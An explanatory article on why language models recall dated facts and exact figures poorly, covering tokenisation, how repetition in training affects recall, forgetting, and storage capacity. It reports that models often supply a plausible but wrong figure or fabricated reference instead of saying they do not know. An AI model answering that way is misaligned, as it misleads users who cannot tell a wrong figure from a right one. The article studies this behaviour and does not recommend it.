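# Why Language Models Are Unreliable on Dated Facts and Exact Figures: Repetition in Training and Temporal Detail

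## What a dated fact is, and why it might be hard to remember

A large language model is a computer program that, given some text, produces words that are likely to follow. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model whose developers have trained it further to produce text in the form of an answer. People use chatbots to look things up, but the answers are more reliable for some facts than for others. A chatbot asked for the capital of France will say "Paris", but one asked for the US unemployment rate in March 2017 will give a believable percentage that may or may not be right.

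The contrast shows up in closed-book use, when the model answers from what it learned in training, without a search engine, document or database. A chatbot that can search the web may look up the published rate. Without looking anything up, it can only supply facts it learned in training, so its answers depend on how it learned them.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model handles text as tokens, chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer string is split into several, and dates and figures are often split in odd places. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) ran the same date through the tokenisers (the programs that split the text) of ten models. The date 27 October 1606, written as 10271606, became 10, 27, 16, 06 in OLMo and eight separate digits in Qwen and Gemma. In Llama 3 and GPT-4o it became 102, 716,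 06, where neither cut falls at the end of the month or the day. Heavier splitting was associated with accuracy up to 10 points lower on unusual dates, in tasks such as adding days to a date or judging whether two strings name the same day.

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), splitting dates into tokens was a major obstacle in languages with little training text, but its correlation with accuracy was much weaker in English, German and Chinese. Both sets of experiments also tested reasoning about dates, not remembering what happened on them. For a question in English, tokens matter for a simpler reason. "Paris" typically takes one prediction, whereas a figure like 2,425.53 takes several, and all of them have to be correct.

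In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For example, if the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", the penalty is about 4.6 for a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, and about 0.7 for one that gave it 0.5. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole body of text.

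The model stores "Paris" in its parameters because doing so makes many sentences easier to predict. The training procedure has no separate way of storing facts. Each time the model processes a statement of a given fact during training, that counts as one exposure. Each exposure changes the parameters slightly, and text about everything else changes the same parameters too. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and in closed-book use they are the model's only memory apart from the words of the question.

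Whether a fact is in the parameters and whether a question brings it out are separate matters. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test that tells them apart. Their opening example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a fact that a model may be able to state in one direction and not in the other. To test for encoding (storage in the parameters), they gave a model the source text from Wikipedia, cut off just before the answer, and had it complete the sentence. A second version kept the same lead-in but ended with a question. The model produced eight responses to each, and the grade was the share correct:

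g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model encodes the fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of these two tasks. It knows the fact, in a stricter sense, if g is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, which ask for the fact in both directions, with two phrasings for each. The criteria differ because one success in a helpful context is evidence that the model has stored the fact, but knowledge shouldn't depend on how the question is worded.

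Recall, in what follows, means the plain version of this: the model produces a stored fact when someone asks an ordinary question about it. Imagine a model that correctly finishes a news paragraph from April 2017 that breaks off just before the new unemployment rate, and then gives February's figure when a user asks for March's. It has encoded the rate and failed to recall it. (With a monthly rate this is harder to establish than with Oasis. A paragraph that mentions last month's figure gives a good guesser most of what it needs, and Calderon and colleagues admitted only facts that the context doesn't give away.)

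### Four parts instead of three

Research on how models store facts has mostly dealt with facts in three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. France, capital, Paris. The subject and the relation together settle the answer. As Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, point out, many facts don't work like this. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single correct ending until someone adds a year. For 2010 it is Real Madrid and for 2020 it is Juventus. They write such a fact in four parts, (a, s, r, o), where a is the "anchor" that fixes the time, and they require that the answer really does depend on it:

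f(a, s, r) ≠ f(a′, s, r) for some pair of times a and a′

A dated fact has a subject, a relation, a time and a value, and the value can change when the time does. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) uses the same four parts and calls them a "knowledge quadruple". A series is a sequence of values for one quantity at regular dates.

Three examples are enough for most purposes. The first is the capital of France. France has had other seats of government, but a question without a date has one answer. The second is the US unemployment rate for March 2017, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics first published as 4.5 percent. The third is the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large US companies, on Tuesday 11 July 2017. It fell 1.9 points that day to 2,425.53, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends near flat* (2017). The date is a good example because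 it was unremarkable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Little movement on a listless day* (2017) describes it as one more day of "listless trading".

| | Capital of France | US unemployment rate | S&P 500 close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | France | United States | S&P 500 |
| Relation | capital | unemployment rate | closing level |
| Time | none needed | March 2017 | 11 July 2017 |
| Value | Paris | 4.5% (first published) | 2,425.53 |
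| Values on record for the same subject and relation | 1 | more than 900 | more than 17,000 |

The last row gives the number of values that compete to answer each question. For unemployment, the number comes from the length of the monthly series, which starts in 1948, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* For the index, it comes from about 251 trading days a year since March 1957, when the index took its 500-company form. The values compete because a model has to spread its probability over possible next tokens after the words "the US unemployment rate in March 2017 was", and percentages for hundreds of different months have followed nearly the same words.

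Raw counts understate the difficulty, because some of the competing figures are nearly the same as the correct one. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics table that runs from January 2007 to March 2017, the unemployment rate ranges from 4.4 to 10.0 percent. In 17 of the other 122 months, the rate was within 0.3 points of its March 2017 value, including January and February 2017, at 4.8 and 4.7 percent. February and April 2007 had exactly the same rate as March 2017. The agency also publishes six measures of joblessness for every month, from a narrow one that counts only people out of work for 15 weeks or longer (1.7 percent in March 2017) to a broad one that includes people who want full-time work but can only find part-time (8.9 percent). The headline rate is the third of the six. So 4.8 percent is correct both for the headline rate in January 2017 and for the fourth measure in March 2017.

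An S&P 500 close also has many similar figures near it. The index fell 1.90 points on 11 July, so it must have closed at 2,427.43 on 10 July. It first closed above 2,400 in mid-May 2017 and above 2,500 in mid-September, so most of that summer's closes begin with the same two digits. Market reports also usually give several numbers together. The Reuters sentence that gives the index's 11 July close also gives that day's closes for the Dow Jones Industrial Average, 21,409.07, and the Nasdaq Composite, 6,193.31.

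### Three kinds of fact with a time in them

People who complain that chatbots are bad with dates may have any of three things in mind, and it helps to keep them apart.

Some facts contain a date but never change, such as a person's date of birth. The subject is the person, the relation is "born on", and the value is the date. Because there is only one answer, the question doesn't need to specify a time. This is a three-part fact like the capital of France, and if a model gets it wrong, the likely reason is that the person is obscure.

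A series, such as the unemployment rate or the S&P 500 close, has one value for each date. The unemployment rate for March 2017 doesn't go out of date, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics may revise it. It may be hard to remember because the series has so many values for other dates.

Other facts change over time, such as who holds an office. Questions about them often leave out the time because the person asking means "now", but the model's training text ends earlier. A model can therefore correctly recall what was true when its training data ended and still be wrong. Adding a year ("who was the prime minister in 2012?") turns the question into one about an ordinary dated fact, with a handful of competing answers instead of hundreds.

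Researchers more often use a two-way split. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected 4,757 questions in seven languages, mostly real queries from users of an AI chat assistant. Trained linguists labelled each question "evergreen" if its answer stays the same, or "mutable" if it changes. The researchers also found outdated answers in older test sets. One set from 2015 gives Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics, but by 2025 the answer was Milan. Another, from 2020, gives Nigeria as Africa's largest economy, but by 2025 it was South Africa.

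The split between evergreen and changing facts is useful for deciding when a model needs fresh information, though models themselves make it only moderately well. Of the twelve that Pletenev and colleagues tested, the best scored about 0.87, where 1 is perfect and random answers earn 0.64. But the split doesn't explain why models do badly on dated figures, because it groups together facts as different as a birthday and a 2017 closing level. Both are evergreen, but the birthday is a single fact about one person, while the closing level is one of more than 17,000 near-identical entries. Any explanation has to account for errors on facts that don't change.

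### The argument

The usual explanation runs as follows.

1. A model's recall of a fact rises with the number of times its training text repeated that fact.
2. Most dated values appear rarely in training text, and nobody can work them out from other facts.
3. To answer correctly, the model has to use the date to pick the right value from among close rivals.
4. A model that lacks the value often produces a plausible one instead of saying that it doesn't know.

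Therefore closed-book answers about precise dated values are unreliable.

The second premise includes a clause about working things out because repetition isn't the only way to get an answer. Few texts mention that 11 July 2017 was a Tuesday, but a model that can do calendar arithmetic can work it out without having seen one. It can't calculate 2,425.53 that way, so someone had to record the figure and the model had to remember it.

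The premises explain different parts of the unreliability. If models recalled rare facts as well as common ones, or if text repeated the 4.5 percent figure for March 2017 as often as it repeats that Paris is the capital of France, models could recall the figure and there would be much less to explain. Similar values are a separate source of error, because a model that has stored 4.8, 4.7 and 4.5 can still attach the wrong one to March. A model that declined whenever it lacked a figure would be unhelpful but wouldn't mislead anyone. Guessing a plausible figure instead makes its answers unreliable, because a reader can't tell a wrong 4.7 from a right 4.5.

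The words "precise" and "closed-book" limit the conclusion. "Precise" means matching the published figure to its last digit, so an answer that puts the March 2017 rate between 4 and 5 percent may be useful but still fails. "Closed-book" excludes any system that looks the number up. The word "most" in the second premise also allows for exceptions. The S&P 500's 20.47 percent loss on 19 October 1987 is a dated figure from a series with thousands of entries, but histories of the stock market have repeated it ever since, so the argument gives no particular reason to expect a model to get it wrong.

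## Repetition: how often a fact must appear before a model recalls it

The first premise is that a model is more likely to recall a fact the more often its training text repeated it. Testing this requires knowing how often the model answers correctly, which is easy to measure, and how often its training text stated the fact, which is much harder. The text runs to trillions of tokens, nobody has labelled the facts in it, and most companies keep it secret. Researchers have used various substitutes for that count, and the choice of substitute matters a good deal for dated figures.

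### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, worked mainly with models whose training text is public. They took questions from two standard test sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and identified the main entity in each question and in its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" the entities are Dante Alighieri and Florence. They then counted the training documents that mention both entities.

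The count is crude but still predicted accuracy well. When the researchers read 300 of the matched documents, 33 percent contained enough to answer the question, 27 percent contained something relevant, and the rest didn't help. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25 percent of TriviaQA questions right when about 10 documents matched and more than 55 percent when about 10,000 did. The pattern held for a second family of models and on Natural Questions. Counting documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, worked less well. When the pair appeared together in fewer than five documents, those simpler counts were unrelated to accuracy.

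Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves. When Kandpal and colleagues gave human annotators the relevant Wikipedia text, the annotators did best on the rarest facts. They also tested the effect of repetition more directly by changing the training text. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web pages, then deleted every document that matched any of 100 questions in each frequency band, about 30 percent of the collection, and trained the model again from scratch. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents, and about as badly as the first on questions that had only a few. It also had less training overall, which probably explains some of the drop, but not why the drop grows with the number of deleted documents.

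They also asked how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts, those with fewer than 100 matching documents. BLOOM's accuracy on these questions rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that trend implied that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, millions of times more than any model had at the time. (Their introduction gives 10^15 for "competitive" accuracy.) They didn't expect more text to help much either, because mostly the same facts were common or rare in five separately gathered collections of training text.

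Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a substitute for repetition in training data that is easier to obtain, the monthly page views of the Wikipedia article on the question's subject. They generated 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 35 percent correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15 percent, one with 20 billion got 16 percent, and the much larger GPT-3 got 19 percent. Mallen and colleagues concluded that increasing a model's size mainly improves its answers about popular subjects.

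This result is less encouraging than the steady rise Kandpal and colleagues found. The two groups defined rarity differently, and models could guess the answers to some of Mallen and colleagues' questions. For example, they could often work out a person's nationality from the name, and accuracy on questions about which country something is in was high whether or not the subject was popular. Such guesses raise the scores for obscure subjects, which makes the effect of repetition look smaller than it is. An unemployment rate to one decimal place, or an index's closing level to two, is harder to guess.

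### Following recall through training

Both groups tested finished models. OLMo's developers have since released the training text for this family of open models, along with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can count how often a fact appears in the exact text a model processed and see when the model starts answering correctly.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo. They used 1,197 facts in 12 languages, with questions like "Where is France's capital located?" Like Kandpal and colleagues, they counted the documents in which subject and answer appear together. At the last checkpoint, after about 1.7 trillion tokens, the probability of a correct answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of this count (a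 correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight line). Going from 10 documents to 100 therefore helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

The relationship was weak at the two earliest reported checkpoints, after about 20 and 41 billion tokens. By 125 billion tokens the correlation was 0.95. Accuracy in English reached about 80 percent after 209 billion tokens and then barely changed, although the model went on to process eight times as much text.

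A correlation of 0.93 describes groups of facts and is less informative about any single fact. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers by assuming that the model recalls any fact that appears in at least a certain number of documents. The best cut-off for English was 108 documents, which predicted 82 percent of outcomes correctly. The model got about 80 percent of the English questions right, so assuming that it knows everything would do nearly as well. The English facts in the test were mostly common ones. In Arabic, the best cut-off was 3,485 documents, and the model still recalled 209 facts below it. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. The exceptions cluster in relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is on, so guessing may also have helped.

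In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with about a billion parameters recalled frequent facts better than rare ones, but frequency alone did not determine which facts it learned and which it later forgot. The point in training at which a fact first appeared may also have played a part. Forgetting is common enough to complicate measurement, since a model can answer a question correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at a later one. For this reason, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) plots recall against the number of times a fact has appeared in training instead of trying to identify the moment the model learns it.

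### A formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one equation. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ran from "Energy", with more than 8 million works in the OpenAlex database of scholarly publications, down to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service looked up each one and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the published record, and a language model judged whether it was on topic. Quality is the product of the two scores and runs from 0 to 1. (Smith co-founded the checking service. Four human reviewers agreed with it on 94 percent of ratings, and the service never passed a reference that they judged fake.)

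The equation is

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P is the model's number of parameters, in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, which stands in for how often the training text covered the topic. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is nearly flat at both ends and steepest where z is 0 and quality is 0.5. Smith and colleagues estimated three constants from the data: α = 1.48 gives the effect of size, β = 0.46 gives the effect of frequency, and γ = −5.19 sets the starting level.

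Take a model with 70 billion parameters and the topic "Renewable energy", with 501,950 works. The logarithms are 1.845 and 5.701, so

z = 1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 5.701 − 5.19 ≈ 0.16

and σ(0.16) ≈ 0.54. For "Biometric voter registration", with 171 works, the same model has z ≈ −1.43 and a quality of 0.19. The table gives the same calculation for three model sizes and three topics.

| Parameters | Biometric voter registration (171 works) | Mobile banking (17,971) | Renewable energy (501,950) |
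|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 70 billion | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 405 billion | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Model size and topic frequency can make up for each other, but a tenfold increase in size has a much larger effect. Ten times as many parameters add 1.48 to z, while ten times as many works add only 0.46, so a tenfold larger model makes up for a topic that is about 1,600 times rarer. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 220,000 works on a topic to reach a quality of 0.5, while one with 405 billion needs about 800.

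Smith and colleagues fitted the constants to 16 models from four families, all of them "dense", meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. Size alone explains 42 percent of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and adding frequency raises this to 60 percent. Some of the remaining 40 percent comes from how developers train their models. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 both come in versions with 70 billion parameters, so the equation gives them identical scores, but their average quality was 0.61 and 0.45, respectively.

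#### Signal and interference

The shape of the equation comes from an idea about storage. Inside a model, a fact corresponds roughly to a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model meets far more facts than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another, and they overlap. This is known as superposition. When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up a little of every fact that overlaps with it:

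r_i = ⟨v_i, v_i⟩ + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨v_i, v_j⟩

Here v_i is the direction for fact i, and the angle brackets measure how much two directions overlap. The first term is the signal and the second is the interference. If the model has N dimensions available for facts, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a larger model has less interference. The model recalls a fact when its signal stands out above the interference. Repetition strengthens the signal, so as models get smaller, rare facts are the first they fail to recall.

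Smith and colleagues assume that signal strength and the number of available dimensions both follow power laws, which is why the logarithms of P and S add in the equation. They present this as a motivation for the formula, not a proof, since other accounts could produce a similar curve. A further result fits their account. Among the references that models got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion, so the larger model could recall less-cited papers.

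#### What the formula leaves open

Scholarly references are an unusual kind of fact because they have a standard format and many other papers repeat them word for word in their bibliographies. Smith and colleagues say they haven't tested whether the relationship holds for numerical quantities, so the constants shouldn't be applied to unemployment rates. Their models also chose which ten papers to list and would naturally list the ones they knew best, whereas a question about the S&P 500 close on 11 July 2017 requires one specific figure.

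The stand-in for frequency is also a problem, because S mixes the number of papers on a topic with the amount of text about them. A topic with 500,000 papers has more text, but it also has more papers to remember, and the individual papers don't each appear 500,000 times. The same ambiguity would affect any attempt to apply the formula to a series such as US unemployment, where an enormous number of articles is spread over hundreds of months.

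In Smith and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. They calculate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many. (The rounded constants above give about 33 trillion.) That is still out of reach, but far below Kandpal and colleagues' 2023 estimates of 10^15 or 10^18. The tests differ too much for this gap to measure progress, and both papers' estimates extend a fitted line far beyond the data.

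### Where the frequency effect is flat

Frequency doesn't always make a visible difference. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that contradict a well-known fact, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" They recorded whether the model answered from memory (Warsaw) or followed the prompt (London). Earlier work by another group had found that models answer from memory more often when their training text mentions the country more often. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test with 218 countries and used general word-frequency lists to estimate how common each country's name is.

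The effect was clear in 17 of the 31 models. Pythia-12B, an older open model, gave the real capital 11 percent of the time for the rarest tenth of countries and 75 percent of the time for the most common tenth. Some others showed no effect. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, the figures were 11 and 9 percent, and for Qwen3-14B they were 2 percent and close to zero.

They suggest that even rare countries may have appeared often enough for the Qwen3 models to store their capitals firmly, since these models trained on about 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia. They also suggest that the word-frequency lists may not match Qwen's training text, which isn't public. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen3 base model (a version without the later chat training) reportedly processed the same 36 trillion tokens and still showed a strong frequency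 effect, from 3 to 43 percent. A model may need to be large and train on a lot of text to recall rare capitals reliably.

A simpler reason for caution about these flat results is that the experiment measures which of two answers a model ranks higher, and a model can have memorized that the capital is Warsaw and still rank the prompt's answer first. Qwen3-14B nearly always favored the prompt's answer when the question had the standard form. When Fouilhé and colleagues instead had it continue a sentence starting "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the memorized capital 95 percent of the time. The standard wording had pushed the score close to zero, which left little room for frequency to change it.

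Frequency also stops mattering in Smith and colleagues' data, but there it is because the largest models do well on nearly everything. Across the 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with frequency (0.02), even though it did badly on the rarest topic. A lack of correlation may therefore mean that a model has learned all the facts in the test. National capitals are among the best-documented facts, and a model that recalls all of them may still be unable to give the S&P 500's closing value on an ordinary day.

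### Copies, wordings and spacing

The repetition of a fact in training text can mean the number of documents that state it, the number of copies of the same text, or the number of different wordings. Suppose a news agency reports that the US unemployment rate fell to 4.5 percent in March 2017, and 200 newspapers print the story unchanged. The training text then contains 200 documents and 200 copies, but only one wording. If 200 economists each write their own sentence about it, there are 200 documents and 200 wordings. Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training, so most of the newspapers' copies would disappear and the economists' sentences would stay.

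Document counts like those of Kandpal and colleagues don't distinguish these cases. They would also work badly for figures, because the method counts documents that contain both the subject and the answer. A document containing "Dante" and "Florence" usually refers to Dante's birthplace or something close to it, but one containing "unemployment" and "4.5 percent" could just as well be about February 2007, when the rate was also 4.5 percent.

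To separate the effect of exact repetition from that of varied wording, researchers have to put facts into the training text themselves. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them while OLMo was training. They inserted some passages ten times word for word, some ten times in different wordings, and some only once, with 100 training steps between insertions. Each insertion raised the probability the model gave to the correct words, but the gain then began to fade. Exact copies produced larger gains, which faded faster. By the end, 2,000 steps after the first insertion, copies and paraphrases had produced about the same improvement.

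Chang and colleagues measured fading by the share of the gain that remained. It fell in proportion to the logarithm of the time since the last exposure:

ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁)

R is the share remaining, t₁ and t₂ are numbers of steps since the last exposure, and a is the rate of forgetting. Most of the loss therefore comes early. Partway through OLMo's training, a was 0.25 for exact copies and 0.21 for paraphrases when the model had seen the test sentence. When the test sentence was reworded, a was 0.25 and 0.23. Forgetting was slightly slower with paraphrases in both tests.

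*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) tested the effect of variety in a much smaller and more artificial experiment. It trained tiny models on 100 made-up pairs of symbols, each embedded in strings generated from up to ten templates. Every model eventually recalled every pair in the templates it had trained on. In some set-ups, though, models could not recall pairs from only one or two templates when tested on a new one, however long training went on. Pairs that appeared in many templates took longer to learn but were eventually recalled better than the rest. Whether this holds for full-sized language models is an open question.

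The best evidence at a realistic scale comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch and inserted randomly chosen texts into the training data up to 256 times each. Because the number of copies of each text was random, the differences in recall come from repetition and not from some texts being easier. The texts included biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and occupation.

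After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied a missing detail with close to 100 percent accuracy when the prompt contained most of the biography. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained only the person's name. Wei and colleagues then trained other models on paraphrases. When the prompt gave everything except one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies chose the correct option 100 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the one trained on paraphrases. When the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better at high repetition. The smaller model couldn't write out the details at all after training on paraphrases.

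So copies help most when the question looks like the training text, but people who ask about the unemployment rate in March 2017 rarely type the opening of an old news story. For questions like theirs, varied wordings help most and are the better guide to recall. The detail in the biographies most like an exact figure was each person's identification code, a long string of random characters. Models could complete the code when the preceding biography was in the prompt, but they never produced it from the name alone.

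In a more recent experiment, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a finished model with 4 billion parameters on one new fact and then on ten more, using either repeated statements or varied examples each time. Whether the model could still answer questions about the first fact depended mainly on how they had taught the later ones. The method used for the first fact made no clear difference. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it often still gave the original statement a raised probability, an example of the gap between storage and recall that a later section covers. Adding facts to a finished model isn't the same as pretraining, but what a model learns afterwards evidently affects what it can recall.

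Wei and colleagues found the same in pretraining. When they inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. It remembered texts inserted in the last quarter better than texts spread throughout. They also inserted the same texts, the same number of times, into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the larger set remembered the texts less well, because the copies were further apart and other material had more time to overwrite them. Chang and colleagues had suggested that if exposures to a fact are so far apart that each gain vanishes before the next exposure, the model never learns the fact, however long it trains. They call this limit the "learnability threshold". They extrapolated it from their forgetting curves and did not observe it directly.

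The relevant measure, then, is a fact's share of the training text. This may be why OLMo's recall of common English facts stopped improving so early, since each fact appeared more times as training went on, but at about the same rate. A dated figure can therefore also become harder to recall even if no mention of it is removed. Each new year of text adds thousands of articles about unemployment, and only a few of them mention March 2017.

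## How much a dated figure asks a model to store

The second premise is that most dated values appear rarely in training text and that nobody can work them out from other facts. The part about working them out can be made precise with the bit, the unit of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model would give the correct value a probability *p* before learning it, storing that value takes

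bits = −log₂ p

This is the training penalty, −ln *p*, converted to bits, with one bit equal to a penalty of about 0.69. When *n* values are equally likely, each takes log₂ *n* bits.

### Guessable and unguessable values

The world has about 195 countries, so a person's country of citizenship would take 7.6 bits to store if all countries were equally likely. A name usually narrows the choice. If a model gives Japan a probability of 80 percent because the name sounds Japanese, and the person is Japanese, the fact takes only 0.3 bits. For this reason, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) leaves citizenship out of its test questions and asks about parents, spouses and birth dates. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) likewise leaves out professions, because there are few of them and a model can guess the common ones.

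The unemployment rate is harder to guess, but the previous month's figure helps a lot. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the rate stays the same in 30 percent of months, moves by 0.1 points in 40 percent, by 0.2 in 20 percent and by 0.3 in 10 percent, with rises and falls equally likely. A month's rate then takes about 2.5 bits to store on average. March 2017, when the rate fell from 4.7 to 4.5, takes 3.3. All 900-odd months take about 2,300 bits, which is less than 300 characters of plain text. Yet a model that had stored only February's rate would still get March's wrong 70 percent of the time, even with the best possible guess.

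A daily close is much less predictable. If the S&P 500 is near 2,400 and typically moves by 1 percent a day, the standard deviation of the next close is 24 points, or 2,400 steps of 0.01. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ steps, the average information is

bits = log₂(σ√(2πe)) ≈ log₂(4.13σ)

which gives 13.3 bits. The best single guess, yesterday's level, matches to the last digit about once in 6,000 days. So the claim that nobody can work out a dated value is nearly true of closing levels and only partly true of unemployment.

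### How many bits a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists, so they knew how much information the biographies contained. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes 16 bits to store, and a university chosen from 300 takes about 8. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it stored, then divided by its number of parameters. This gave about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

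Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. They measured how much better than chance a model predicted the strings, and added more strings until the total amount memorized stopped rising. GPT-style models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The most recent measurement is by Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*. They looked for the smallest model that could perfectly memorize a set of random three-part facts, with up to 40,000 exposures to each fact. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, the smallest model stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

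The figures differ partly because the studies set different tasks. Morris and colleagues' models only had to continue a string, while Allen-Zhu and Li's had to connect a name with a value across many wordings, which is closer to answering a question. The figures also depend on how the models were trained. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the two settings that earlier studies had tuned, their models needed far more parameters to store the same facts.

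The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on which parameters are counted. The largest set in that experiment contained about 700,000 bits, and the model that memorized it had only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. Counting only those parameters gives about 150 bits per parameter. But the table had a row for every person or thing in the facts and made up 99 percent of the model, and including it lowers the figure to 2.2.

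Newer models don't seem to store facts more efficiently. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested models on 1,311 questions whose answers can't be worked out, such as the year an institution was founded. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over the same period, small models improved quickly on reasoning tests.

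### An estimate for 34 years of closing levels

A series of 8,488 daily closing prices covers about 34 years of trading. At 13.3 bits each, the prices contain about 113,000 bits. A model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, so the series would take up 0.0007 percent of its capacity.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. If the index typically moved 0.5 percent a day instead of 1 percent, each close would take one bit less. If the model couldn't use the previous close and knew only that the index was somewhere in a 1,000-point range, each close would take 16.6 bits and the series 141,000 bits. The second case may be more realistic. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on the longitudes of companies and on the differences between them. The models gained nothing from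 the overlap and seemed to store the differences as if they were unrelated facts.

Basareh and colleagues' largest test is a useful check because each of its facts contains 14 bits, about as much as a close. A model with roughly 320,000 parameters memorized 49,920 of these facts, nearly six times the number of closes in the series.

Over the same period, 4,000 stocks have about 34 million closes, which take about 450 million bits to store. That bit count is on the high side, because a $50 stock that moves 2 percent a day needs about 9 bits per close, not 13. The table shows what share of an 8-billion-parameter model each set of closes would fill at four measured storage rates.

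| Storage rate | One index (8,488 closes) | 4,000 stocks (34 million closes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per parameter (1,000 exposures) | 0.0007% | 2.8% |
| 1 bit per parameter (100 exposures) | 0.0014% | 5.6% |
| 67 parameters per fact (Lu and colleagues) | 0.007% | 28% |
| 0.05 bits per parameter (100 exposures, mixed with other text) | 0.03% | 113% |

The third rate comes from Lu and colleagues' estimate that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table, to memorize the 15 billion facts in Wikidata after 100 passes through them. The fourth comes from an experiment described below. Whichever rate is right, lack of room can't explain why a model fails to recall a closing value for a single index, though it could explain such failures for the closing prices of a whole stock market.

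The number of exposures is more likely to be the constraint. Lu and colleagues' models memorized almost nothing accurately when they went through a list of facts fewer than about 35 times, and their capacity kept growing until about 1,000 times. Stating each of the 8,488 closes 1,000 times, in sentences of about 25 tokens, would take about 210 million tokens. Morris and colleagues note that one 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so this would be a tiny part of its training text. A developer who wanted a model to know the series could easily supply the text, but ordinary web text is very unlikely to repeat every close so evenly.

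### The same parameters store everything else

The estimate compares one series with the whole capacity of a model, but a model uses the same parameters for grammar, reasoning, programming and every other fact. Lu and colleagues found direct evidence that different tasks compete for this capacity. A model trained on company facts memorized fewer of them when it was also trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

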